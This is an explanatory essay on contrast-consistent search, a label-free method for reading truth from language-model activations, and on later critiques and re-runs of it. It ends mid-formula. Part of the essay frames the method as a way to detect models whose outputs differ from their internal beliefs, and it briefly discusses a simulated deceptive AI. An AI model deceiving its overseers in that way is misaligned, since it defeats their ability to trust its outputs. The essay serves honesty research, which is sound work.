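# How quickly contrast-consistent search was corrected, and what the episode shows about research practice

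## The method and its reported results

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for reading, from a language model's internal computations, whether the model represents a statement as true or false, without anyone supplying the right answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) released it in December 2022 in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, and the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted the paper as a poster for its 2023 meeting. Researchers who study how to keep advanced AI systems honest took it up at once. Within about a year, several of them had re-run the code, tried the method on new data and analysed its training objective, and their findings counted against much of the original interpretation.

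### Activations, probes and baselines

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, usually a thousand or more. These lists, called activations, contain the information the model has extracted from the text so far, but people can't interpret them by looking at them.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the usual linear form, which multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds a constant and turns the result into a prediction. To build a probe for sentiment, a researcher would collect film reviews, label each one positive or negative, record the model's activations on them, and adjust the weights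 until the predictions matched the labels. If the probe then does well on new reviews, the activations contain information about sentiment. But later layers may never use that information, as Barez and colleagues point out, and the probe may have picked up something that merely correlates with the property, as a word's frequency does with its part of speech.

A probe's score also needs to be compared with something. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines an experiment that yields a score of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low, which can't be judged from the number alone. Researchers therefore use a baseline, a simpler method whose score shows how much of a new method's result is due to its new part. One baseline always guesses the most common answer. Another trains the same probe on a randomised version of the model, and it often does better than one might expect, because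 even random features preserve a good deal of information about the input. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a related check, in which researchers train the probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can only memorise, and subtract that accuracy from the real one. An upper bound such as human performance shows how much room is left for improvement. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a model has already seen its test questions, describes the consensus from Belinkov's survey this way: probe accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control. Most of this was in print well before CCS appeared.

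### The missing labels

An ordinary probe needs labels, which may not exist for the questions that most concern safety researchers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. Latent knowledge is what a model represents internally as true, whether or not its output states it, and the problem is how to extract it. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief might tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. If the system predicts the footage correctly, it in some sense "knows" about the tampering, but the people watching the screen do not.

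The obvious remedy is to train the system to answer questions on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest on hard ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two things this training could produce. A "direct translator" converts the system's own picture of the situation into human terms, while a "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the footage. Both give the same answers on the easy cases, so they have the same training loss (the number that training is meant to reduce), and nothing in the data favours the honest one. This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that the training objective does not distinguish the intended feature from others that satisfy it equally well.

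Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since formalised the difficulty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. CCS falls outside the theorem because it looks at activations and uses no feedback on behaviour, but the worry about identifiability applies to any training objective, including that of CCS.

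In a companion essay, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits* (2022), Collin Burns, the paper's first author, explained why he wanted a method that didn't need labels. Human feedback works while people can check a model's answers, but stops working when the model knows more than they do. Burns argued that a method that never uses human judgements need not fail at that point, so its success on questions people can check is some evidence that it will work on questions they can't. He also ruled out relying on the model's own answers, because a model that has learned to predict human text mostly produces what people would write, including their errors.

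The method relies on the fact that if a statement is true, its negation is false. Burns reasoned that few other properties inside a model behave this way, and that tracking truth would help a model predict text, since true text tends to be followed by more true text. Earlier work had found that features such as sentiment often correspond to a direction in activation space, which a linear probe can find. One might therefore search, without labels, for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite values.

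### How the algorithm works

CCS starts from contrast pairs, each of which is the same question written twice, once with each of its two possible answers attached, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". For a film review, the answers might be "positive" and "negative". Where a dataset had more than two categories, as with news topics, Burns and colleagues paired the right category with a randomly chosen wrong one. Exactly one text in each pair is correct, and the algorithm uses no labels showing which.

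The researcher runs both texts through the language model and records the activations at the last token of each. The method does not change the model.

The next step is normalisation, which matters because every text in one group ends in "Yes" and every text in the other ends in "No", and that difference is bound to show in the activations. A probe that gave 1 after every "Yes" and 0 after every "No" would be perfectly consistent under negation without having learned anything about which answers are true. Burns and colleagues therefore compute the average activation of the "Yes" texts and subtract it from each of them, then do the same for the "No" texts. (They also rescale each group, which they regard as less essential.) Both groups then have a mean of zero, which removes the average difference between "Yes" and "No". Differences that vary from one question to the next remain, and these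 should include whether the answer is true.

The probe is linear. It takes a weighted sum of the normalised activations, adds a constant, and passes the total through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Write p+ for the output on the "yes" text and p− for the output on the "no" text, and read each as the probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the weights to make the sum of two quantities small, averaged over all pairs:

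consistency loss = (p+ − (1 − p−))²

confidence loss = (the smaller of p+ and p−)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that output 0.5 for everything would also make this term zero. The second term prevents this by pushing one of the two probabilities towards zero.

If the probe gives p+ = 0.9 for the "yes" text of a pair and p− = 0.2 for the "no" text, the second output implies a probability of 0.8 for "yes". The consistency loss is therefore (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. The confidence loss is the square of the smaller output, 0.2² = 0.04, so the total loss is 0.05. A probe that gives 0.5 for both texts has a consistency loss of zero but a confidence loss of 0.25, so its total loss is five times as high. To get a single answer, CCS averages the two estimates of "yes", 0.9 and 0.8, which gives 0.85. Any average above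 0.5 counts as "yes".

Training takes little compute because it adjusts only the probe's weights. Burns and colleagues start from random weights and train for 1,000 passes over the data. They repeat this ten times and keep the run with the lowest loss, a selection that also uses no labels.

### The sign choice

The CCS loss can sort statements into two groups that respect negation, but it doesn't determine which group is true. If the probe had given 0.2 to the "yes" text and 0.9 to the "no" text, the losses would again be 0.01 and 0.04, but the answer would be "no" with the same confidence. The remaining step, the sign choice, decides which group is true, and it does use labels. Farquhar and colleagues (2023) call this step "truth-disambiguation" in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*.

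Burns and colleagues settled this in their evaluations by scoring the probe both ways against the test labels and reporting the higher accuracy, which they mention in a single sentence. This takes only one yes-or-no decision from the labels for a whole test set, whereas an ordinary probe uses a label for every training example. But it changes how to read low scores. As a review posted under Burns's essay in January 2024 noted, CCS can never do worse than chance under this rule, while the methods it competes with can. The rule also slightly raises scores near chance. A classifier that flipped a coin on each of 400 test questions, the usual number here, would average about 52% if someone always reported the better of its two scores.

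An appendix to the paper describes a way to tell which group is true without using labels. If the probe puts two unrelated statements in different groups, one must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement and joining them with "or" makes a true one. Where the probe puts these compound statements would show which group is which, provided the model can handle the logic. Burns and colleagues did not test the idea. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, a workshop paper by Bashkansky and colleagues (2023), later used conjunctions in this way to remove the last labels from the method.

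### Accuracy against asking the model

The experiments covered six language models and ten datasets. The datasets included film and product reviews, news topics, reading comprehension, everyday physical reasoning and the endings of short stories, all recast as questions with two possible answers, so random guessing scores 50%. The experiments used 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), with 40% kept for testing and about nine phrasings of the questions per dataset.

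They compared the accuracy of CCS with that of two other methods. The first, calibrated zero-shot, gives the model the question with no worked examples and takes the answer it rates as more likely, after correcting for any general leaning towards one of the answers. The second, logistic regression, is an ordinary linear probe trained with the correct labels. It serves as a ceiling, because a probe trained without labels is unlikely to find an answer in the activations that a probe trained with them cannot.

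| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised probe (ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The last row gives the main result, an average of 71.2% for CCS against 67.2% for asking the model. These averages leave out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Leaving it out is defensible, since its zero-shot score equals the supervised ceiling, as one would expect after that training. But with T0 included, the averages are roughly 72.3% and 71.1%, and the advantage of CCS shrinks from four points to a little over one. The paper's abstract gives the four-point gain as a result across six models, although the average covers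 five.

The gain is also uneven across models. T5 improved by 12.7 points, more than the other four models combined, and CCS did slightly worse on RoBERTa than asking the model directly. Burns and colleagues put the standard error of their averages at no more than about 0.8 points, so the overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance in the selection of questions. That figure does not account for the selection of models. With only five models, and most of the gain coming from one, it is hard to say how large a gain to expect on a sixth.

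Still, the result surprised people, mainly because it had not been obvious that a method with no labels and no access to the model's answers could do much better than chance. CCS's 71.2% accuracy was well above that. Its accuracy also varied about half as much as zero-shot accuracy from one phrasing of a question to another, with an average standard deviation of 3.2 points against 6.1.

Burns and colleagues ran several further tests of whether the probe had found something general. They trained it on one dataset and tested it on the others, in case it had only learned, for example, that "positive" is the more likely label for a product review. It mostly transferred well. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, marginally better than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. The method needed little data, and sometimes did well after training on a single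 contrast pair. Two simpler ways of finding a direction, one of them principal component analysis (PCA), came within about a percentage point of its accuracy.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" also argues that CCS does more than recover the model's outputs. The test used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in masked words. Its inputs were Amazon reviews with nothing masked and the candidate answer moved to the middle of the sentence, so the output at the end should have carried little information. The outputs still gave 71.6% accuracy, while CCS reached 93.7%. This is decent evidence that activations can hold information the outputs don't reveal. It doesn't show what that information is, because the sentiment of a product review is hard to distinguish from the truth of a statement about that sentiment.

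### The misleading prefix

The most striking claim was that CCS keeps working when a model gives wrong answers. To test it, Burns and colleagues put absurd questions and answers before each real question. One answer places the 1992 Olympics on the moon, and another gives 42 as the square root of a banana. A model that imitates its context should then continue with false answers. If its activations still separate true from false, a probe could in principle detect when a model's outputs differ from what it represents as true.

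The results on UnifiedQA, a version of T5 with extra training in answering questions, fit that pattern. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The supervised probe's accuracy hardly changed.

The prefix had little effect on the other five models. Zero-shot accuracy dropped by 2.8 points on T5, 2.3 on T0 and less than one on DeBERTa, and it rose on RoBERTa and GPT-J. The claim that the probe withstands misleading prompts therefore depends on UnifiedQA, since it can only be tested on a model that the prompts mislead.

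Even where a prefix with incorrect answers lowered the model's accuracy, the reason is unclear. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* reports in a footnote that a prefix with correct answers had much the same effect, and suggests that the prefix may lower accuracy simply because it is unlike the text the model learned from. The paper also examines which words the model assigned high probability after the prefix. Many were numbers and other irrelevant tokens, which the paper takes as some evidence that the model was imitating its context. They could as easily be a sign of confusion, and a confused model cannot stand in for a lying one, which would represent the truth but output something else.

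The result also depends on which part of the model is probed. UnifiedQA has an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that writes the answer, and the robust result comes from the encoder. When Burns and colleagues applied CCS to the decoder, the prefix lowered its accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as in the zero-shot score. The experiment was designed to support a broader claim, but it supports only the claim that, in one model, the prefix disturbed the later stages of processing and left usable information intact in the earlier ones.

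### A small number of truth-like features

These results would matter little for future, more capable models unless the direction that CCS finds is the model's own belief. Representing what a person would say about a question helps a language model predict human text, and human opinion respects negation just as truth does, since someone who thinks a claim is true thinks its negation is false. Truth and human opinion are therefore both truth-like features, meaning properties in the activations that behave consistently under negation. Burns acknowledged in the companion essay that CCS might find the wrong one, and guessed that the models of the time might contain only a rough version of "what a human would say is true".

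Burns answered with the hypothesis that a model will consistently represent only a few truth-like features. It may be useful for a model to work out whether a statement is true and whether people would believe it, but it would rarely be useful to work out what Bill Gates in particular would think of it, unless the prompt asked for that. If there are only a few such features, researchers could list them by running CCS, then searching again for a direction that also has a low loss but whose answers do not correlate with the first, and so on. The model's own belief would be on the list, and picking it out would take only a few bits, a bit being the answer to one yes-or-no question. Burns imagined that one to three bits would be enough, which means choosing among two to eight candidates. He thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would probably not make much difference.

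He also sketched how to find those last bits without labels. If only two candidates remained, human opinion and the model's belief, researchers could ask the model questions that are too hard for any person. The human-opinion feature should hover around 50%, because people would not know the answers, while the belief feature should give confident ones. (Burns credits this idea to Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher.) A third candidate, what a deceptive AI system would say, would be harder to exclude, because such a system would be just as confident. For this candidate, Burns suggested looking at the cases where its feature disagrees with the model's belief. A simulated liar has to keep track of its lies, so its representations should predict those cases better than the honest feature's would.

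The plan depends heavily on the first step. In the example of the guarded diamond, training could not separate two candidates that fitted the data equally well. Burns accepted that CCS would face the same ambiguity and bet that there would be few enough candidates to sort through afterwards. He relied on the intuition that logical consistency is a demanding property and that a model would not use capacity on perspectives it seldom needs. He had no count of truth-like features in any actual model. The loss function is also less demanding than his argument assumes, because it rewards any property that holds for exactly one text in each pair, even one unrelated to belief, and does not check logic itself.

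The paper's experiments could not test the hypothesis. People wrote or checked the answers in the ten datasets, so a probe that tracked human opinion would have scored about the same as one that tracked the model's own belief. The average score of 71.2% is compatible with either.

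## Objections made by reading the paper, December 2022 and May 2023

Two early critiques of CCS needed no new experiments. Robert Huben, a blogger, published the first in December 2022, within weeks of the paper's release. Scott Emmons, a machine-learning researcher, published the second in May 2023. Both appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post their work. Huben mostly asked what the results meant and what else the probe might have found. Emmons drew a conclusion that few readers had from a comparison Burns and colleagues had published in their paper.

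Huben liked the paper. In his first post on it, *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge (Burns, Ye, et al)*, he explained CCS through its loss function and described it as a new layer trained on data that has structure but no labels. He thought the method would be just as interesting if it had failed to raise accuracy, because it worked so differently from prompting the model for an answer. He put his reservations in a second post.

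### What an accuracy of 71% means

The simplest reservation was about the probe's accuracy. It was 71% accurate, and Huben did not think anyone should trust such a probe to detect whether an AI system planned to kill people. This is a judgement about usefulness, which no experiment would settle, and Burns more or less shared it. In *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits*, he called CCS a prototype and acknowledged that it still occasionally scored no better than chance. Some of the errors also reflect the limits of the models, since even the supervised probe was wrong about one time in six.

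Huben also complained that the experiments had measured the wrong thing. Burns and colleagues compared the probe's answers with the correct answers, but the paper's title is about discovering what the model knows, and a model can be mistaken. If a model has false beliefs about 20% of the questions in a dataset, a probe that read its beliefs perfectly would score 80%. A probe that scored 85% would look better, even though it must sometimes be reading something other than the model's beliefs.

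Huben understood why Burns and colleagues had tested CCS this way, since nobody had an independent measure of what a model knows. But the tests left open whether CCS would work on the questions that matter most for safety, such as whether the model intends harm. Burns and colleagues had listed a related limitation. CCS requires that a model can judge whether a statement is true and that it does so while processing the text, and they did not know when both conditions hold.

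This objection is an argument about what the experiments could establish, and nobody can test it directly without the missing measure. But researchers can build cases in which the truth and some other feature correspond to different answers, and check which answer the probe's output matches.

### Prompts and role-play

Two of Huben's other objections were predictions that someone could have tested immediately. One was that plain zero-shot prompting might be too weak a baseline. Language models are sensitive to instructions, so accuracy might rise if the prompt began by describing the model as an advanced AI that answers factual questions correctly. Huben suggested adding such a sentence and rerunning both zero-shot and CCS.

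The paper's own figures suggest that the choice of baseline mattered. Calibration alone raised average zero-shot accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%, a gain slightly larger than CCS's advantage over the calibrated version. A phrasing one standard deviation better than average would have brought zero-shot accuracy to about 73%, although CCS would also have gained from a good phrasing, by a smaller amount, and finding the best phrasing takes labels. A stronger baseline might have removed CCS's reported advantage, but it would not have changed the finding that a probe trained without labels can do well above chance. Burns and colleagues had also written that beating zero-shot was not their main goal.

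The other prediction was about role-play. Burns had guessed that a model would consistently represent only a few truth-like features, but Huben pointed out that GPT models are very good at playing characters. A future model might hold hundreds of truth-like features, including the views of a superhuman anarcho-syndicalist and those of a superhuman liberal. These would disagree in complicated ways, and the majority would not necessarily be right.

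Finding a test that picks out the right feature without labels is harder than dealing with a large number of features. The number is not really what divides Burns and Huben, since picking one candidate out of several hundred takes eight to ten bits, and Burns had already said that ten bits would probably be about as manageable as three. His main proposal for a test, asking questions too hard for any person, would not exclude a simulated superhuman partisan, because such a character would answer them confidently. Burns had also suggested in his essay that a model might simulate every author who could plausibly have written the text it is given, which is closer to Huben's picture than to a list of two or three features.

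Huben acknowledged that the model's own knowledge might give a stronger signal than the characters' opinions, and asked for an experiment. Google DeepMind researchers ran one a year later for *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. About half of the probes they trained on one dataset followed a character's opinion instead of the truth.

### A noisy yes/no signal

Huben's most technical objection was to normalisation, which subtracts each group's average activation so that the probe can't simply detect whether a text ends in "Yes" or "No". He argued that the subtraction might fail if the model's record of that word contained errors.

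Take a feature that is +1 when the text ends in "Yes" and −1 when it ends in "No", except that 10% of the time it has the wrong sign. (Huben left the error rate open.) The average over the "Yes" texts is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, and the average over the "No" texts is −0.8. Subtracting these gives:

| Text | Share of its group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", right sign | 90% | +1 | +0.2 |
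| "Yes", wrong sign | 10% | −1 | −1.8 |
| "No", right sign | 90% | −1 | −0.2 |
| "No", wrong sign | 10% | +1 | +1.8 |

Both groups now average zero, as intended, but no value has changed sign. A classifier that checks only whether the number is positive can still tell "Yes" from "No" nine times out of ten. With several such features with independent errors, a small neural network could take the sign of each and go with the majority, which would be more accurate still. A linear probe can't do this, because it adds the values without taking their signs first, and the sums again average zero in both groups.

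Huben claimed that such a feature would score very well on the CCS loss, but that depends on how the errors are distributed. If errors occur independently in the two texts of a pair, exactly one text has the wrong sign in 18% of pairs. The feature then has the same sign for both texts, which the consistency loss penalizes heavily. In that case, the lowest total loss a linear probe can reach with this feature is about 0.18, compared with 0.20 for a probe that ignores the activations and outputs 0.4 for every text.

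Rarer errors make the feature more consistent but much weaker. With one error in a hundred, the loss could fall to about 0.03. But normalisation would leave most texts at +0.02 or −0.02, and the probe would have to stretch that tiny difference across most of the range from 0 to 1. In real activations, other variation would probably obscure it.

Huben's worry is more serious if the errors are shared, so that both texts of a pair have the wrong sign or neither does. The two texts then always fall on opposite sides of zero, and the loss can come arbitrarily close to zero even though the probe is sorting the questions into groups of 90% and 10% for reasons unrelated to truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* later proved a general version of this point.

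When Huben raised the problem by email, Burns replied that "it also empirically just seems like the method works", rather than finding odd features of this kind. Huben was satisfied, and wrote that he had mentioned the possibility mainly to make people aware of it. CCS's average accuracy of 71% supports Burns's reply, because a probe that tracked the final word, or some arbitrary division of the questions, would score about 50% on these balanced datasets. But an average can't rule out odd features in the cases where CCS scored at chance, which is where one would expect to find them. The loss function also still permits such features, so the same method might find one on new data.

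### The comparison in the paper

Emmons divided CCS into two parts: building contrast pairs, and searching the activations for a direction that satisfies the consistency conditions. He reported that other researchers repeatedly credited the search for CCS's success and almost never mentioned the contrast pairs. Yet Burns and colleagues had tried two methods that used the same contrast pairs without CCS's loss, and both did nearly as well as CCS.

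One of them was principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique for finding the direction in which a set of points is most spread out. For each question, Burns and colleagues subtracted the normalised activations of the "no" text from those of the "yes" text. They then found the direction in which these differences varied most, and classified each question by which side of zero its difference fell on along that direction. The two texts are almost identical apart from the answer they give, so the differences should vary mainly with which answer is correct. PCA does not use probabilities or include a term for negation.

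The second method looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters, one on each side of zero. It minimises the variance within the two clusters divided by the total variance. Burns and colleagues used this ratio because a network could stretch one direction and shrink it again in the next layer without changing its behaviour. Stretching changes the variance along that direction but not the ratio. Emmons called the method linear discriminant analysis, which is similar but, unlike this method, normally requires labels.

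Emmons quoted average accuracies of 69.2% for PCA and 69.8% for the clustering method, against 71.2% for CCS. These match the comparison in the first version of the paper, dated 7 December 2022. A later version gives 70.1% and 70.2% for the two methods. Those figures were already in an appendix to the first version, among the results with and without the misleading prefix, and the caption describes the setting as the same. Both sets of figures are below.

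| Model | CCS | PCA (main text) | PCA (appendix) | Clustering (main text) | Clustering (appendix) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 62.1% | 64.6% | 65.7% | 62.6% | 63.6% |
| DeBERTa | 78.5% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 76.8% | 77.9% |
| GPT-J | 61.7% | 59.9% | 60.8% | 60.7% | 61.9% |
| T5 | 71.5% | 66.7% | 68.3% | 69.7% | 67.4% |
| UnifiedQA | 82.1% | 78.3% | 78.8% | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| T0 | 77.6% | 58.9% | 65.3% | 76.7% | 79.0% |
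| Mean without T0 | 71.2% | 69.2% | 70.1% | 69.8% | 70.2% |

In both sets of figures, each mean is the correct average of the five scores above it. PCA gives the same result on the same data, so some detail of the data or processing presumably changed between the two runs. That change moved PCA's average by 0.9 points, nearly as much as the 1.1-point gap between PCA and CCS in the later figures.

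Emmons reported that PCA and the clustering method reached 97% and 98% of CCS's accuracy. On the later figures, they reached 98% and 99%. These percentages understate the gap because guessing already scores 50%. Counting only accuracy above 50%, PCA achieved 91% of what CCS did on the first figures and 95% on the later ones. Of CCS's four-point gain over zero-shot, PCA achieved 2 points on the first figures and 2.9 on the later ones. The new loss could therefore account for as much as half of that gain, even though it contributes little to overall accuracy.

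The averages also leave out T0, on which PCA did badly. T0's inflated zero-shot score is a weaker reason for excluding it when comparing two probes on the same activations. With T0 included, CCS averages about 72.3%, clustering 71.0% or 71.6%, and PCA 67.5% or 69.3%, depending on the set of figures. Emmons's claim that simple methods come close to CCS is therefore better supported for clustering than for PCA, at least across all six models.

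The paper's appendix further supports Emmons's argument, though his post does not mention it. When Burns and colleagues added the misleading prefix on UnifiedQA, the clustering method's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 83.4%, and PCA's fell by only 2.1 points, compared with 9.5 for zero-shot, so the resistance to misleading prompts did not depend on the consistency loss either.

### Why variance rewards consistency

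It may seem a coincidence that a general-purpose technique from statistics finds nearly the same thing as a loss function built around the logic of negation. Emmons explained it with a short derivation that he credited to Nora Belrose, another researcher. Choose any direction in the activations, and write u for the score of the normalised "yes" text along that direction and v for the score of the "no" text. PCA chooses the direction in which u − v has the greatest variance, and the variance of a difference is

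Var(u − v) = Var(u) + Var(v) − 2 Cov(u, v)

Writing E for the average over all pairs, Var(u) is E[u²] − E[u]², and Cov(u, v) is E[uv] − E[u]E[v]. Normalisation has already made E[u] and E[v] zero, which leaves

Var(u − v) = E[u²] + E[v²] − 2E[uv]

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, so they reward confidence. The last term adds to the total when u and v have opposite signs and subtracts from it when they have the same sign, so it rewards consistency. A pair with scores of 0.9 and −0.9 contributes (0.9 + 0.9)² = 3.24. A pair with two scores of 0.9 contributes zero, and a pair with scores of 0.1 and −0.1 contributes only 0.04.

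The connection with CCS is closer still if one replaces the sigmoid with a straight line, so that scores from −1 to 1 become probabilities from 0 to 1. Then p+ = (1 + u)/2 and p− = (1 + v)/2, and the consistency loss for a pair becomes (u + v)²/4. Since (u − v)² = 2(u² + v²) − (u + v)², it follows that

Var(u − v) = 2(E[u²] + E[v²]) − 4 × average consistency loss

Among directions with the same overall spread, then, the one that PCA prefers is the one with the lowest consistency loss.

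The two methods are still not equivalent. PCA can rate an inconsistent pair as highly as a consistent one if the scores are large enough. It treats scores of 1 and 0 the same as scores of 0.5 and −0.5, because the difference is 1 in both cases. With the straight-line probabilities, the first pair has a CCS loss of 0.5 and the second a loss of about 0.06. The sigmoid in CCS also limits how much a few extreme pairs can contribute, and PCA has no such limit.

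Given the derivation, PCA's success does not show that consistency is irrelevant, because subtracting one text's activations from the other's and looking for variance already rewards consistency. The comparison does show that a specially designed loss was hardly needed for this purpose, and it weakens the case that the logic of negation picked out the truth. PCA finds whatever makes the difference between the "yes" and "no" texts vary most from one question to the next, and on these datasets that often happened to be correctness. Schouten and Bloem (2025) later turned CCS into an eigenproblem, the same type of calculation as PCA, and obtained similar accuracy. Almost three years after the original paper, they still described its two-part objective as only partially understood.

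### The missing constant

Emmons offered a possible explanation for the remaining gap of one or two points. The CCS probe adds a learned constant, or bias term, to its weighted sum, while PCA and the clustering method always split the questions at zero. If zero was the wrong threshold, the simpler methods would have lost accuracy for a reason unrelated to the consistency loss. Emmons suggested choosing the threshold by looking for two clusters in the scores, or comparing the methods with a measure that does not depend on a threshold.

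The way CCS makes its predictions counts against this explanation. It answers "yes" when the average of p+ and 1 − p− is above 0.5, which happens exactly when p+ is greater than p−. Both probabilities come from applying the same increasing sigmoid to a weighted sum plus the same constant, so the constant cancels and p+ is greater whenever the weighted sum for the "yes" text is greater. CCS therefore classifies each question as PCA does, by whether the difference between its two texts falls above or below zero along the chosen direction. The constant can affect which direction CCS learns during training, so it might still account for some of the gap, but it does not give CCS a better threshold.

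This strengthens Emmons's main argument. After training, CCS and PCA are the same kind of classifier applied to the same differences, and only the choice of direction distinguishes them.

### The case for contrast pairs

Emmons thought the contrast pairs were the most valuable part of the paper. He advised anyone building on it to start with PCA on the differences, which is simpler and extends easily to several directions at once. He also thought ideas like contrast pairs get too little credit in academic machine learning, and new loss functions get too much.

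Taking differences between paired texts had a precedent. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for the concept of gender in word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. They subtracted the numbers for "he" from those for "she", did the same for nine other pairs, and ran PCA on the ten differences. A single direction accounted for most of the variation. Burns and colleagues cited this work and noted that it required people to know which word in each pair was female, whereas their own method doesn't require anyone to know which text in a contrast pair is true.

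Emmons's comparison removes the consistency loss and keeps the contrast pairs, so it shows that the loss is largely dispensable but gives less direct evidence that the pairs produce the accuracy. To show that, one would also have to remove the pairs and see the accuracy fall. Some of the accuracy may not require learning at all, as Fabien Roger had found two months earlier by scoring probes with random weights. In August 2023, Angsten and Hays reported in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* that CCS and other methods based on contrast pairs perform worse when a dataset contains unequal numbers of each answer. The original datasets contained equal numbers, so they did not reveal this weakness.

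### Five months with the numbers in print

Anyone who read the paper in December 2022 could have made Emmons's main point. Burns and colleagues included the comparison with PCA, which Emmons praised, and mentioned in their introduction that PCA could often find the truth. But they presented this near the end of the results as evidence that truth is a prominent feature and easy to find, rather than as a test of whether the new loss was necessary. The abstract describes CCS as finding a direction that satisfies logical consistency properties, and that was the explanation people repeated.

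The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, came close to the point in its newsletter. *MLSN 7: An Example of an Emergent Internal Optimizer* explains that CCS relies on a statement and its negation having opposite truth values, and notes that the method resembles the 2016 work on gender, which used PCA. It does not mention that Burns and colleagues had run PCA themselves. Huben also came close. He pointed out that only one of the six models had been misled, citing the appendix table on the misleading prefix, which also contains the PCA and clustering scores.

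Emmons later speculated in a comment that CCS had spread so widely for three reasons. The paper came out soon after the report on eliciting latent knowledge, when that problem was new and exciting; interpretability was arguably the leading research direction in AI alignment; and CCS gave "truth" a clear mathematical form, so people wanted it to work. The third reason may best explain why readers overlooked the PCA result, since a loss derived from the logic of truth is a much more attractive explanation than the direction of greatest variance. Roger had a similar impression in March 2023, writing in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* that people "often got a bit carried away" with what they took from the experiments.

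Other researchers had begun to build on the paper by late January 2023, when four participants in a training programme for alignment researchers were asking for feedback on *Possible ways to expand on "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision"*. People who wrote their own code had more reason to compare the alternatives. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, found that CCS results could vary greatly between runs, datasets and models, and based its own method on the PCA variant instead.

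## Fabien Roger's re-run of the experiments, March 2023

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, ran CCS himself and published his findings in March 2023, three months after the release of CCS and two months before Emmons's post. His write-up, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, appeared on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI alignment. Burns and his co-author Haotian Ye had answered many of Roger's questions before publication. Burns replied in the comments, accepting some criticisms and disputing others.

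Roger used a modified version of Burns and colleagues' code, whose original release contained major bugs. Of the six models, he chose UnifiedQA, which had given the highest accuracies, and GPT-J, which was trained only to predict the next token and was closest to the models he cared about. Unless he was testing something else, he took activations from the same places they had, the last layers of UnifiedQA's encoder and of GPT-J. For each model he kept only the datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy, and he ran every experiment with ten random seeds.

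Roger's 90% rule removes questions that the model may be unable to answer, so errors on the rest are more likely to come from CCS. But it also keeps the datasets on which right and wrong answers are easiest to separate. Supervised probes averaged only 78.1% on GPT-J in the original experiments, so the rule must have excluded some of that model's datasets. Roger's accuracies are therefore not comparable with the paper's overall average of 71.2%.

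One of Roger's results favoured Burns and colleagues. They had trained a separate probe on each dataset and tested how well it transferred to the others, although readers could take a figure in Burns's essay to mean that a single probe covered every task. Roger trained one probe on all of a model's datasets together, and it did about as well as the separate ones. CCS is therefore unlikely to be finding an unrelated feature for each dataset. Roger added that nobody yet knew whether the shared feature was the model's belief. Burns agreed, and also doubted that current models had beliefs in any deep sense.

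### Probes with no training

Burns had written that, before the paper, it wasn't clear to him that anyone could beat chance using unlabelled activations. Roger tested how much of that success required training. He gave probes random weights, didn't train them, and scored them by the paper's own rules. On some of the easier datasets, they averaged 75% accuracy.

The sign choice accounts for part of this. If a probe gets a fraction *a* of the questions right, the rule reports whichever is higher, *a* or 1 − *a*, which is the same as

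reported accuracy = 50% + the distance between *a* and 50%

A probe that scores 35% therefore counts as 65%. Reversing the sign of every weight reverses every answer, and a random draw is as likely to produce a probe as its reverse, so *a* averages exactly 50%. The reported figure averages more than 50% because it is 50% plus the distance of *a* from 50%, which is never negative. For coin flips on 400 questions, that distance averages about 2 points, but for Roger's probes it averaged 25.

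The other 23 points must come from the activations. A simple model gives an idea of how strong the signal has to be. Suppose that the differences between paired activations form two bell-shaped clusters of equal size, one for questions whose answer is "yes" and one for questions whose answer is "no". Let *s*² be the variance between the clusters divided by the total variance within them. A random direction then has an average reported accuracy of roughly

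½ + arctan(*s*)/π

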